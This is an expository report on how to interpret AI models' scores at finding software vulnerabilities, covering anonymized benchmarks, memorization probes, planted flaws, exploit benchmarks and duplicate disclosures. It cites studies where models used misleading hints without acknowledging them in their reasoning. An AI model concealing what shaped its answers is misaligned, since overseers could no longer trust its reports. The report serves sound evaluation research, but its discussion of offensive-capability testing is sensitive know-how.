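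The reasons for failure also changed. In the main evaluation, Yang and colleagues attributed 35% of failures to not working out which rule the application was supposed to enforce. With the names restored, that share was 5%, or 7 of 142 failures. This fits the idea that the name supplied product knowledge, since someone who knows a product knows what its users should be able to do. However, a remembered advisory would also reveal which rule was broken. The comparison is also loose, because the main evaluation covers all 132 flaws and the researchers assigned some of the named runs to another category by default when their records were too thin.

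AnonVul counts only the target flaw toward the score. If the program's name steers agents toward the part of a product where past researchers found problems, it will raise the score even if the agents find no more flaws in total.

### Whether the disguise makes the task harder

A model could also do worse on anonymized software because it has lost meaningful names that help it understand code, even code it hasn't memorized. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced the names of variables, functions and classes in programs without changing what the programs did, then asked models to predict their output. First-attempt accuracy fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on one set of programs and from 85.4% to 71.2% on another. Le and colleagues attribute this to names acting as triggers for memorized patterns, but accuracy could equally have fallen because descriptive names make code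 easier to follow, as they do for people.

This objection applies less to AnonVul than to wholesale renaming, because AnonVul keeps the vocabulary of roles and permissions. But AnonVul lacks a control test, with and without the disguise, on flaws that no model could have seen. If the disguise hurt performance on those flaws too, memory of them couldn't be the reason.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, ran such a control for ordinary coding tasks. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, in which a model has to repair the code. They reworded each problem, renamed the project's files and symbols, reordered its functions, and replaced the code near the fault with equivalent code. The solve rates of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The researchers also tested each change separately on three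 models, and renaming lowered their solve rates the most.

They then applied the same disguise to 110 problems created after the release of one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. The disguise increased its average number of actions by 76% on the old problems but by only 8% on the new ones.

So the disguise itself doesn't seem to make problems much harder. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one model with few successes. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes on the old problems. Losing the same share on the new problems would have meant four or five fewer successes out of 19, which ordinary variation between runs could hide. The control also can't distinguish the effect of remembering a fix from the effect of knowing the code. The new problems may come from projects the model knows less well, and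 Chen and colleagues found that the disguise added the most effort in popular, long-established projects.

Extra effort matters for AnonVul because of its 20-minute limit. In one case Chen and colleagues describe, a model needed 37 actions to repair a fault in Django, a popular web framework, and 217 to arrive at the same repair when the code was disguised. Under a tight limit, the slower attempt would have counted as a failure. Yang and colleagues tested a longer limit of 60 minutes and $50 on ten flaws that no system had solved, and added two stronger models. Of the 160 planned attempts, the model providers' safeguards blocked 21 and only eight succeeded, five of them within the original limits. Lack of time therefore explains few of the failures on the hardest flaws, but it may explain more on easier ones such as Copyparty.

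### Clues that remain

An imperfect disguise causes the opposite error. If a model still recognizes the software, its score on the anonymized version partly reflects memory, and the gap between its scores on the two versions will be too small. Yang and colleagues remove the clues they know about and acknowledge that others may remain. Even a few clues can be enough. In *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025) garbled programming and mathematics problems until a person couldn't have understood them and key instructions were missing. Every model they tested could still solve some. An agent with AnonVul's source code has far more information than that, including the application's full logic.

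There is some evidence that AnonVul's disguise works. Yang and colleagues report that agents sometimes tried to guess which product they were looking at and were usually wrong. Their finding covers only the guesses that agents wrote down.

A more direct way to test a disguise is to use it on a model that has certainly memorized the answers. In *RustMizan* (2026), researchers deliberately trained models on a test set for vulnerability detection in Rust, a programming language, then gave them altered versions of the same code. The alterations removed up to 71.2 points of the F1 score that the models had gained from this training at locating the faulty lines. But the contaminated models from the Qwen family were still very accurate at the simpler task of deciding whether code was vulnerable at all, so a disguise can suppress a model's memory of where a flaw is without suppressing its memory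 that the code has one.

Not every old set of flaws shows signs of memorization. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré (2026) compared how eight open-source code models performed on familiar and altered inputs from 19 benchmarks. Memorization appeared to help unexpectedly little on CVEFixes, a widely used collection of vulnerability fixes that many researchers suspect is contaminated. The models may have generalized, as Djiré suggests, or the alterations may have been too mild to hide the originals. The result also might not apply to the models in AnonVul, which may have memorized more.

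### Whether to remove an expert's knowledge

AnonVul's anonymization removes everything that a product's name might bring to mind, though only knowledge of the target flaw itself is clearly an unfair advantage. If a model will be used to search that same product, it is fair for it to have an expert's familiarity with the product and to know its past flaws, which are a sensible guide to where new ones might be.

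When models can see the program's name, their score reflects legitimate knowledge of the program, but it is also inflated to the extent that they remember these particular flaws. The flaws that matter in a real search will be unpublished, so models won't be able to recall them.

The anonymized score is the better guide for private software, though it may be too low even there. A company that tests its own product can give the model the product's name, its manual and a description of its interfaces. An agent testing "operations-console" without source code gets none of this. If the gain on Copyparty came from knowing about the search interface, a page of documentation might have produced most of that gain.

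The two scores are therefore best read together. The anonymized score comes closer to measuring what a system can do without help from memory, and the difference between the two scores shows how much the name helped but not why it helped.

### Asking for the answer without the code

Building AnonVul required working copies of 132 applications, each in a vulnerable and a patched version. Other checks take less work and test more directly whether a model has memorized a benchmark. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) used two such checks while studying whether AI agents can recognize false alarms from conventional code scanners. Its main test set, the OWASP Benchmark, has 2,740 small Java programs, 1,415 of which contain a flaw. The programs and their answers have been public for years, so models could have seen them in training.

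Xiong and Zhang gave each model only the identifier of a test case, such as "BenchmarkTest00171", and asked whether the case was vulnerable. A model that had memorized the answers should do well even without seeing the code. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 51.6% of the time, GPT-5 51.0% and DeepSeek Chat 49.8%. They conclude that the models hadn't memorized the answers.

This is reasonable evidence that the models have not memorized an answer key they can look up by number. A model that knew 10% of the answers and guessed the rest would have scored about 55%. But a model that answered "vulnerable" every time would have scored 51.6% on the full set, the share of vulnerable cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored exactly that. The match may be a coincidence, but if the model gave the same answer throughout, the probe revealed little about its memory.

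More importantly, the near-50% scores don't show whether a model can recognize a program from its code. A serial number is a poor reminder, and a model might recognize the code without having linked the answer to the file name. In the same way, a person who has read a hundred detective novels may not know who the murderer is in number 47, but may remember as soon as they read the first page.

The wording of the question matters too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5, given the correct repair, questioned other models for up to 15 turns and changed its approach according to their replies. A separate model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both the problem and the repair, including line numbers, from the task's identifier alone. OpenAI chose its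 strongest examples, so they don't show how often this happens. They do show that a model can sometimes recall a task from its identifier, and that a model may have memorized a task even if a single question doesn't reveal it.

Chen and colleagues instead had human experts reveal each SWE-bench Verified problem piece by piece, without the code, and note when a model produced specific details it hadn't yet been given. Every model did so on more than 65% of the problems and recalled parts of the actual repair or its tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure includes cases where the model only named an affected file or function, some of which could be good guesses by a model that knows the project.

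Positive results therefore also need a baseline. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites work by Liang and colleagues in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but also up to 53% elsewhere. The 76% alone would greatly overstate how much the models remembered from the benchmark.

### Searching transcripts for signs of recall

Xiong and Zhang also searched 15,636 transcripts of agents working on the OWASP Benchmark for phrases such as "training data", "memorized" and "I've seen this before". They found no case in which an agent claimed to have seen the benchmark or its answers.

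Yang and colleagues found prior knowledge in nearly a third of their named attempts, but they counted any concrete use of what a model knew about a product, whether or not it mentioned where the knowledge came from. A search for the three phrases above would have missed the run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned to "known Graylog vulnerabilities". It would also have missed OpenAI's clearest example, in which GPT-5.2 was solving a Django problem and noted that a parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". The tests required that parameter, although the problem description didn't explicitly ask for it. The software differs too, since the OWASP programs are artificial exercises with no product history to mention.

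Even a broad search can find only what a model writes down. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, studied 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had led one of 12 open-weight models to a wrong answer on a multiple-choice question. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its answer. In another 11.8% they appeared in neither, so even a search of both would have missed those cases. A search of only the answers would have missed about two-thirds of all the cases.

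Both shares are approximate because they depend on keywords such as "source" and "pattern", which a model can use without referring to the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used a different method, which included a panel of AI judges, and found that the same 12 models varied in how often they acknowledged hints that had changed their answers, from 39.7% of the time to 89.9%. For some models, a transcript that never mentions the hint is therefore much weaker evidence that the hint had no effect than it is for others.

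Models may fail to mention relying on memory even more often than they fail to mention using hints. The hints in these experiments were in the prompt, where the model could refer to them directly. Nothing marks what a model learned in training, and it may give a remembered answer with no sign that the answer came from memory.

Even if both probes find no sign of recognition, the model may still have recognized the code without saying so. Xiong and Zhang therefore ran a third check, on 50 scanner alerts from five C and C++ projects. The fixes that defined the code versions they used came 10 to 12 months after Claude Sonnet 4's training cutoff. The agent identified 21 of the 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed one real problem. The exact rate is uncertain with so few alerts, but the agent is very unlikely to have achieved this result by remembering the fixes.

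## Testing on planted flaws and on software with no known flaw

Evaluators can test a model on a held-out target, whose answer was not public when the model's training data ended. They can plant a new flaw in real software, or give the model current software and ask for a flaw that nobody has published. This avoids much of the problem of estimating how much the model has memorized, which evaluators face when they split published flaws by date or disguise a program that has a published flaw.

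| | Planted flaw | Current software with no known flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **What the evaluators know** | Where the flaw is and how to trigger it | Which flaws are already public, but not whether any others exist |
| **What the model may have memorized** | The rest of the program, and any older flaw that the planted one imitates | The program and its past flaws |
| **What a success means** | The model found a flaw that somebody put there | The model found a real flaw, which may or may not be new |
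| **What a failure means** | The model missed a flaw | The model missed a flaw, or there was none to find |

### The AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, the largest test of this kind at the time. Seven teams entered automated systems that combined language models with conventional security tools. The systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on code from 24 open-source projects, including curl. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organizers had planted 63 flaws, and a system had to prove each discovery with an input that triggered the flaw.

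DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43. DARPA first put the total at 70, a figure that also appears in a DARPA interview about the competition and would make the discovery rate 77%. The announcement also gives the patching rate as 68% of the flaws the systems identified, but 43 is 68% of all 63 flaws and 80% of the 54 found. DARPA (2024) counted 22 planted flaws found at the semifinal a year earlier, or 37% of the total.

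More than half of the planted flaws could be found without a language model. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyzed the final using data from the organizers. They ran a standard fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes, on the same targets. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, for a total of 34 out of 63. The comparison favored the fuzzer, because the researchers ran it only on entry points that led to a planted flaw.

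The competing systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and that number is a better guide to what the language models added than the 54. Other tools in the systems may account for some of the 22, but one team used only ordinary fuzzing and language models and still found several flaws that the fuzzer alone had missed. For 15 of the 22, the search was easier because the systems were asked to check a recent set of changes to the code, which meant searching at most about 1,400 changed lines and whatever they affected instead of a whole program.

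*ZeroDayBench* reports a much less favorable result for language models. It tested whether agents could find and patch 22 critical flaws, which it describes as novel, in open-source code. It focused on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1, all from late 2025, and concluded that such models could not yet solve the tasks autonomously. This doesn't contradict DARPA's 86%, because DARPA counted a flaw as found if any of seven purpose-built systems triggered it, whereas an agent in *ZeroDayBench* had to find and repair the flaw. All three models have since been replaced by stronger ones, so the result no longer describes the best models.

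### Copies of famous flaws

Most of the planted flaws in DARPA's final were handmade imitations of older, published vulnerabilities. The organizers used imitations to avoid flaws already in the models' training data. A few of the 63 were real, unpublished flaws that the organizers had come across.

A planted imitation of a known flaw is new in the sense that no advisory names the file it is in. A model that can recall the original still has an advantage, because it can look for the same sort of mistake, perhaps in the sort of function that tends to contain it. For most imitations, this advantage seems as fair as any other that comes from general knowledge of error types. Finding an imitation is evidence that the model can recognize a known pattern, but not that it could find a type of flaw nobody has described.

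The advantage becomes unfair when the copy is very close to the original. One of DARPA's targets was a July 2013 version of Log4j, a Java logging library, with an expression-injection flaw. Log4Shell, probably the most widely reported vulnerability of recent years, is the same type of flaw and entered Log4j in the same month. The target therefore looks like a reconstruction of Log4Shell, and the training data of any model trained after 2021 will include a great deal about that flaw. This target accounts for one of the 63 flaws, so it hardly affects the total, but a benchmark made mostly of such copies would again measure memory.

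A planted flaw also stops being held out once evaluators publish it, and DARPA promised in August 2025 to release its challenges.

### Flaws that look planted

Planted flaws can be easier to find than real ones because they don't look like ordinary mistakes. Three of the flaws in DARPA's final were backdoors marked with the word "flag", as in hacking exercises, and the right repair was to delete them. Five others were the same mistake repeated within one function of the networking program shadowsocks. Three systems patched some of these without triggering them first, because they recognized the pattern.

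The tasks that asked systems to check a set of changes contained a subtler clue, the size of the changes. Sets with a planted flaw had between 163 and 1,407 lines, while sets without one had from about 3,200 to more than a million. A system could have told from size alone whether the organizers had planted a flaw, although there is no sign that any did.

Other planted flaws were artificially hard. Every system missed two flaws in curl that an input could reach only after cryptographic transformations, which language models kept getting wrong. Organizers can largely choose how hard planted flaws are, so the 86% score on this set doesn't show what share of real flaws the systems would find.

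The best evidence on how planted and real flaws differ comes from older research on fuzzers. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers for more than 80 years of processor time, mostly on programs with automatically inserted bugs. Some of the programs also contained real bugs with CVE numbers, 50 in all, and the fuzzers found none of them. In tcpdump, which displays network traffic, they found 59 of 76 planted bugs and none of 28 real ones, and in the database program SQLite they found 24 of 56 planted bugs and none of 18 real ones.

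Bundt and colleagues suggest that the planted bugs were too close to the code that a program runs most often. That explanation may not apply to DARPA's flaws, which people wrote by hand, or to language models, which read code as well as run it. Reading also creates a problem, because a model might notice an odd variable name that a fuzzer would never see. *OpenAnt* (2026) cites research in which detectors based on language models did substantially worse on flaws from real repositories than on synthetic benchmarks. Those benchmarks include small artificial programs, so the difference is probably larger than it would be for flaws planted carefully in real programs.

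### What the agent is told

A score on any of these tests also depends on what the evaluators tell the agent about the flaw. Zhang, Ji and colleagues varied this in BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 flaws for which software projects had paid rewards, or bounties. In the hardest setting, the agent gets the code and a running copy of the software, but no information about the flaw. The second setting adds the flaw's CWE category (the general type of weakness), and the third adds the title of the original report. In the easiest setting, the agent gets the whole report and only has to produce a working exploit.

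The researchers tested agents built on models from early 2025. Agents given no information about the flaws found ones worth $5,855 in bounties. When they were told the category of flaw, the total rose 75% to $10,275. With the whole report, individual agents succeeded on between 32.5% and 67.5% of the 40 flaws. The dollar totals are a rough measure because bounties ranged from $10 to $30,485, so one flaw with a large bounty could outweigh many with small ones. Even so, naming the category made a large difference. It narrows the search and confirms that a flaw of that kind exists.

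CVE-Bench offers a similar choice of settings. It consists of 40 web applications with known flaws, and the agent has to cause one of eight kinds of damage, such as gaining extra privileges. The agent gets a description of the flaw in the "one-day" setting but not in the "zero-day" setting. These names are confusing because the flaws are already known in both settings. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI uses the zero-day setting on 34 of the applications and also withholds their source code.

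In CVE-Bench, "zero-day" means that the instructions give the model no hint about the flaw. The flaws themselves became public in May and June 2024, so a recent model may have been trained on descriptions of all of them. The OpenAI scores that Epoch AI collected also come from runs with web browsing, which might let an agent look up the advisory for an application it recognizes. A high zero-day score therefore shows that the model needed no hint from the evaluators, but not that it could find a flaw unknown to everyone.

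A model that solves 60% of a benchmark may have found the flaws unaided or followed instructions written by the people who had found them. CyberGym, a widely used benchmark, gives the agent a description of each flaw, so its scores measure the second kind of task. Even an agent that gets no description usually knows that there is a flaw to find, unlike a person auditing real software.

### Real flaws found along the way

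DARPA's targets were real programs, so the systems could find flaws that nobody had planted. Several targets contained no planted flaw. The semifinal produced one such discovery, in SQLite. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, 6 in C code and 12 in Java, and Zhang, Park and colleagues later listed 25 across ten projects.

The unplanted flaws are stronger evidence of discovery than the planted ones because no one had written an answer in advance. However, one of DARPA's 18 is a duplicate, since maintainers had independently found and fixed it. Most of the 25 on the later list are faults such as integer overflows and programs that run out of memory, and some maintainers would probably call a number of these ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities. As in any search of real software, nobody can calculate recall.

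In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) accepted this limit and gave five models 12 hours to search each of 11 well-known programs, including OpenSSL and SQLite. Each search began with the inputs a fuzzer had built up over 72 hours, so the easily reached parts of the program were already covered. The researchers scored the models on how much further into the code they could get, and counted bugs separately.

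In the September 2026 paper, the five models found 13 distinct bugs in six of the programs. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview found seven, GLM-5.2 five, Kimi-K2.6 four and DeepSeek-V4-Pro two, with some overlap. Qwen3.7-Max found none. No model found a bug in OpenSSL. The researchers confirmed the bugs by hand. They were looking for hangs and incorrect behavior as well as security problems, so the 13 aren't necessarily vulnerabilities.

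The bug counts also didn't follow the coverage score closely. GLM-5.2 found one more bug than Kimi-K2.6 but scored slightly lower, and Qwen3.7-Max reached 80% of the top model's score but found no bugs. A model must reach new code to find flaws in it, but measuring coverage seems to be a poor substitute for counting the flaws found.

Shi and colleagues also devised a task with a known answer and no planted flaw. They picked places in real programs that a fuzzer had reached and asked models to write inputs that reached them too. The fuzzer's input, which was never public, proves that a solution exists. The best model, Qwen3.8-Max, succeeded on 55% of 60 such tasks when it could check its progress. The task avoids both memorized advisories and unnatural flaws, but it tests only one part of discovery because the model doesn't have to notice that anything is wrong.

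### A test that should score zero

ZeroPath, a company that sells security tools for software developers, released a much harder test in July 2026. CatastropheBench uses the latest versions of seven programs on which much of the internet depends, including OpenSSH, nginx and Firefox. The agent gets the source code but no internet access, and it has to achieve remote code execution, which means making the target run a command the agent chooses. None of the seven had a publicly known flaw that would allow this. Valentine (2026) explains in *Introducing CatastropheBench* that the agent isn't told whether an exploitable flaw exists, and there may be none.

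An automatic check requires proof that the command ran, so a persuasive report alone scores nothing. For full marks, the exploit must also work on a second build of the program that the agent has never seen. ZeroPath expects a score of zero and would treat any higher score as an emergency, reporting the exploit to the software's maintainers first.

ZeroPath's *Introducing CatastropheBench* (July 27, 2026) reports the benchmark's first round of testing, with 19 runs each for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The agents submitted ten attempted exploits, but none of the runs succeeded.

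The 38 failures are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Ten of the Opus 5 runs were refusals, which don't show that the model couldn't do the task. ZeroPath had also added 2010 and 2015 versions of six programs, so only some of the runs were on current software. The seven current programs and 12 older versions make 19 targets, which suggests that each model had one try at each. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of success on each current program would still fail on all seven nearly half the time.

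An agent can also score zero for several reasons. It may have found no flaw, found one that doesn't allow remote code execution, or found a suitable one but failed to exploit it. Models can evidently find many flaws in a program and still score zero. ZeroPath itself cites a report from Mozilla that one AI model had found 271 of the 423 security bugs fixed in Firefox 150, yet neither model tested on CatastropheBench broke into Firefox.

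The older versions are not held out in the same way, because researchers have had more than a decade to publish flaws in them. The models failed even on these versions, where memory might have helped. Building a working exploit may have been the main obstacle, or these versions may have few flaws of the right kind in ZeroPath's setup.

ZeroPath used two deliberately vulnerable programs to check that its scoring could register a success, so a broken test is an unlikely explanation for the zeros. The check doesn't reduce the other uncertainties. Valentine says that a zero applies only to the tested agents, software and time limit. It is not evidence that AI is safe or that the seven programs are secure.

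A success would be far more informative, because the model would have found and exploited a flaw with no published answer to copy. That holds only while the flaw stays unpublished. ZeroPath plans to keep the current versions fixed so scores stay comparable, and to release a new set if a public exploit lets models succeed by reproducing it.

The July result covers models that are no longer the strongest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, reports that the model substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cybersecurity tests. Opus 5's score of zero, with more than half of its runs refused, is no basis for predicting how Mythos 5.1 would do.

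### Tests that the developer keeps private

Some developers keep their tests private so that the tasks can't leak into training data. Anthropic has an internal test based on OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. In April 2026 Anthropic described running its models on roughly a thousand OSS-Fuzz repositories and grading the worst crash each model could cause on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does next.

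In that round, Claude Mythos Preview reached the top tier on ten fully patched targets, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each had one crash at the third tier. The security vendor Xint repeats these figures in its white paper *You Don’t Need Mythos. You Need a System* (2026). According to Epoch AI, by June 2026 the test also had a crash rate, which was 80% for Mythos 5, 76.7% for Mythos Preview and 61.5% for Opus 4.8. The April counts and the June percentages measure different things, so they don't form a trend. In September, Anthropic listed OSS-Fuzz among the tests on which Mythos 5.1 beat Opus 5 by a wide margin.

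The scale combines finding a flaw with exploiting it, and models don't always improve at both together. In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic says the model had improved at identifying vulnerabilities but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. A gap between those two models on the upper tiers is therefore weak evidence of which finds more flaws. The rate of basic crashes comes closer to measuring discovery, although not every crash is a vulnerability.

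Keeping this test private protects it only partly. Anthropic can keep its selection of tasks and its grading secret, but the repositories and many old OSS-Fuzz bug reports are public, so a model could have learned about flaws in these programs without seeing the test. Secrecy does prevent other people from posting solutions and makes it harder for anyone outside the company to train a model for a high score. Anthropic both trains the models and runs the test, so it has to guard against training for a high score itself.

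Outsiders can't check a private test for mistakes. When Epoch AI examined CyberGym, which is public, it found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the intended flaw, and it adjusted the scores accordingly. It couldn't do the same for a private benchmark from the security company XBOW, which would not or could not confirm further details. Anthropic's crash rates have the same problem. An 80% crash rate would be astonishing if every target were fully patched, but much less so if some still contained bugs that a fuzzer had already found. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the test to see which is closer to the truth.

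These figures are therefore most useful for comparing Anthropic's own models with one another, if the company tested them under the same conditions. They are much less useful for comparing those models with other companies' models or for estimating how many flaws a model would find elsewhere. CatastropheBench needs less secrecy because it has no answers to leak. ZeroPath has published the test environment and scoring code, and would withhold only a successful exploit.

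## Checking that a finding in real software is new

When a model reports a flaw in current software, the claim that the flaw is new rests on indirect evidence, such as the age of the faulty code or the lack of earlier reports. Anthropic turned to current software partly because its tests on published flaws had become hard to interpret. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) mention that the model sometimes referred to other people's published walkthroughs when asked to exploit known flaws in the Linux kernel. They argue that zero-days remove this doubt because a flaw nobody knew of can't have been in the training data, so the model's discovery "must be genuine".

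A finding is new if nobody knew about the flaw before, but it is impossible to check what everyone knows. When Anthropic announced the model's findings, it used "zero-day" in its usual sense of a flaw unknown to the software's developers. Developers can easily be unaware of a forum discussion of the flaw, a fix in someone else's copy of the code, or a report that another company is about to send.

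### How old the flaw is

Anthropic's best-known examples are old flaws. Developers work out a flaw's bug age by tracing the commits that changed the faulty lines back to a version without the flaw. The fix sometimes identifies the commit that introduced the flaw. *rpcsec_gss* (markj, 2026), which repaired a flaw that Mythos Preview had found in the FreeBSD operating system, does this in a "Fixes" line. Anthropic's public record of the finding, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, dates that commit to November 3, 2008. Anthropic reported the flaw on March 19, 2026, when it was a little over 17 years old.

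Some flaws have more than one possible starting date. One flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, began as a mistake in 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers reorganized the code around it. Carlini and colleagues correctly count from 2010 and call it a 16-year-old vulnerability. Counting from the original mistake would add seven years. Dating errors can be larger than seven years, as with curl's cookie flaw.

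If the date is right, a high bug age shows that earlier reviewers missed the flaw or didn't report it. Carlini and colleagues write that every fuzzer and every person who had reviewed FFmpeg's code missed the weakness, but they can't know that, because someone may have found it without reporting it. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) cites a RAND Corporation study of a private collection of zero-days, in which outsiders publicly rediscovered only 5.76% in an average year. The collection's owners knew about flaws that would have looked undiscovered to everyone else.

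Someone may also have noticed part of a flaw without recognizing it as a security problem. Developers introduced the oldest of Anthropic's examples, a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, when they added a networking feature in 1998. It combines two mistakes, each normally harmless without the other. In 27 years, a programmer could have mentioned one of them on a mailing list without anybody calling it a vulnerability. There is no evidence that this happened, but the flaw's age isn't evidence that it didn't.

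### A fix in a related project

Throughout the 17 years that FreeBSD had the flaw, anyone could read about nearly the same mistake in another project. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), a critical blog post, reports that FreeBSD's code and an MIT library both descend from code written at the University of Michigan. MIT fixed its copy in 2007, and FreeBSD imported the unfixed code a year later. The public catalogue lists the MIT flaw as CVE-2007-3999, an overflow in the corresponding function.

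The blog post concludes that the 2007 fix was in Mythos Preview's training data and that the model's discovery was "just retrieval". The fix had been public for so long that it probably was in the training data, but it doesn't follow that the model retrieved it, and the post offers no output in which the model mentions MIT's library. The post also describes the flaw as a textbook overflow and reports that all eight open-weight models tested by AISLE, a security company, could detect it. A model that checks whether data fits in a buffer could find such a flaw without retrieving MIT's version. However, those eight models may also have trained on the 2007 fix, so their success doesn't rule out retrieval.

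Nobody has shown which explanation is right. Carlini and colleagues ran the model without internet access, so it couldn't have looked up MIT's fix, but it could have learned about the fix in training. Their statement that the flaw went overlooked in FreeBSD for 17 years is still accurate. The flaw was new to FreeBSD's developers, who had to repair it, even if the model recognized it from elsewhere.

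### Searching for variants

Some searches deliberately start from a fixed flaw and look for the same mistake in places the fix didn't reach, which security researchers call variant analysis. Google's Big Sleep, which found curl's cookie flaw, has worked this way. *From Naptime to Big Sleep* (2024) describes a search of SQLite in which Big Sleep's developers gave the agent recent code changes, including the SQLite developers' explanations, and asked it to look for related problems that might remain. It found a memory error that SQLite's developers fixed on the day they received the report, before the faulty code had reached an official release.

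The SQLite error is hard to classify. No one had reported or fixed it, so it was new by the usual definition, even though its bug age was very low. But the agent began with a strong hint. Herr and colleagues, who studied how often people find the same flaw independently, would even count some variants as rediscoveries, because they include closely related flaws that are functionally identical.

If the earlier fix doesn't also repair the variant, maintainers have a new flaw to fix, wherever the idea came from. As evidence about the model, though, a variant is like DARPA's planted imitations, which a model can find by recognizing a known pattern. The credit "Google Big Sleep" on a fix doesn't show whether the system started from an earlier flaw.

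Mythos Preview received much less help. Carlini and colleagues essentially asked it to find a vulnerability in the program, and assigned each copy of the model a different file so that they wouldn't all return the same flaw. The model could still have drawn a starting point from memory. The Big Sleep experiment is easier to interpret in that respect because its developers know which earlier changes the agent saw, whereas people who weren't involved in training Mythos Preview can't tell whether it had a starting point for the FreeBSD flaw.

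### When several people report the same flaw

The most direct way to check that a finding is new is to look for an earlier report or fix. A reporter can begin by testing the latest version of the software. Many evidently don't, since the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* warns that a significant part of reports concern bugs that developers have already fixed. Earlier reports of unfixed vulnerabilities are harder to find because projects usually discuss them in private, so a reporter who searches every public source can still submit a duplicate.

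Duplicate reports used to be rare on the Linux kernel's security list. In April, Willison (2026) quoted Willy Tarreau, who helps to handle the list's reports, as saying that duplicates now came in daily and that this had "never happened before". By May, Tarreau (2026) reported in *Documentation* that he had seen up to three reports of one issue within two days. According to new kernel documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026), bugs found with AI surface among several researchers at once, "often on the same day". Torvalds, who created Linux, blames the duplicates on people finding the same things with the same tools.

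Other projects have the same problem. In a mailing-list discussion called *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing program Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs are reported more than once. He added that so far each invalid report had been invalid in a different way. In the same discussion, the kernel developer Greg KH (2026) said that different groups were reporting the same issue within the few days it took to merge a fix.

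Shared tools probably explain much of the increase in duplicates, but the growing number of reports would have caused some increase even if everyone had used different tools. Tarreau said the list had gone from two or three reports a week, about two years earlier, to between five and ten a day. If ten times as many people search the same code, there are about a hundred times as many pairs of reports that could match.

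### How common rediscovery was before language models

Herr and colleagues provide the best available comparison from before language models. They examined records of 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, and calculated a rediscovery rate, the share that had at least one duplicate from a different party.

| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | With a duplicate | Rediscovery rate |
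|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The rediscovery rate counts flaws rather than reports, so one flaw that had eleven duplicate reports counts the same as a flaw with one duplicate. The rate also covers only the period between the first report and the public fix, since people have little reason to report a flaw afterward. A project that fixes flaws within a week will therefore seem to have less rediscovery than one that takes three months.

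Errors and gaps in the records can raise or lower the measured rediscovery rate. The first version of the study put the rates for Chrome and Firefox about three percentage points higher. Some of Chrome's supposed duplicates had come from Google's own automatic testing system, or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. Two groups found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other, but the study doesn't count it as a rediscovery because OpenSSL's records credit only one discoverer.

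Samba's third is well above 12.7%, but the two figures aren't closely comparable. Bagnall was giving an impression, and he was talking about all valid security bugs, whereas Herr and colleagues left out most of the less serious ones, which seem to attract more duplicates. Bugcrowd, which runs programs that pay people to report flaws, told the researchers that its rediscovery rate was 16.9% for the most serious category but 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two. A project with a third of its flaws reported twice wouldn't have been very unusual in 2017.

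Tarreau's account is better evidence of a change, because he compared the same list at different times. Duplicates also arrive sooner now, within days for the kernel. Of the 77 rediscovered Android flaws, only 20 had their first duplicate in the same month as the original report, and the average delay was about a month and a half.

### Independent or first

A duplicate report may still come from a genuine discovery. For example, Neel Mehta of Google and researchers at the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found Heartbleed, a bug that had been in OpenSSL for years. Showing that a finding was independent, meaning that the finder didn't get it from someone else, requires different evidence from showing that it was first.

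Showing that a finding was first means establishing that no earlier report or fix existed, but to show that it was independent, it is enough that the finder had no access to one. Duplicate reports can help show independence, because if two groups privately report the same flaw on the same day, neither group's model can have trained on the other's report. A finding can be first without being independent in any strong sense. This would be true of the FreeBSD finding if the model had recalled MIT's fix.

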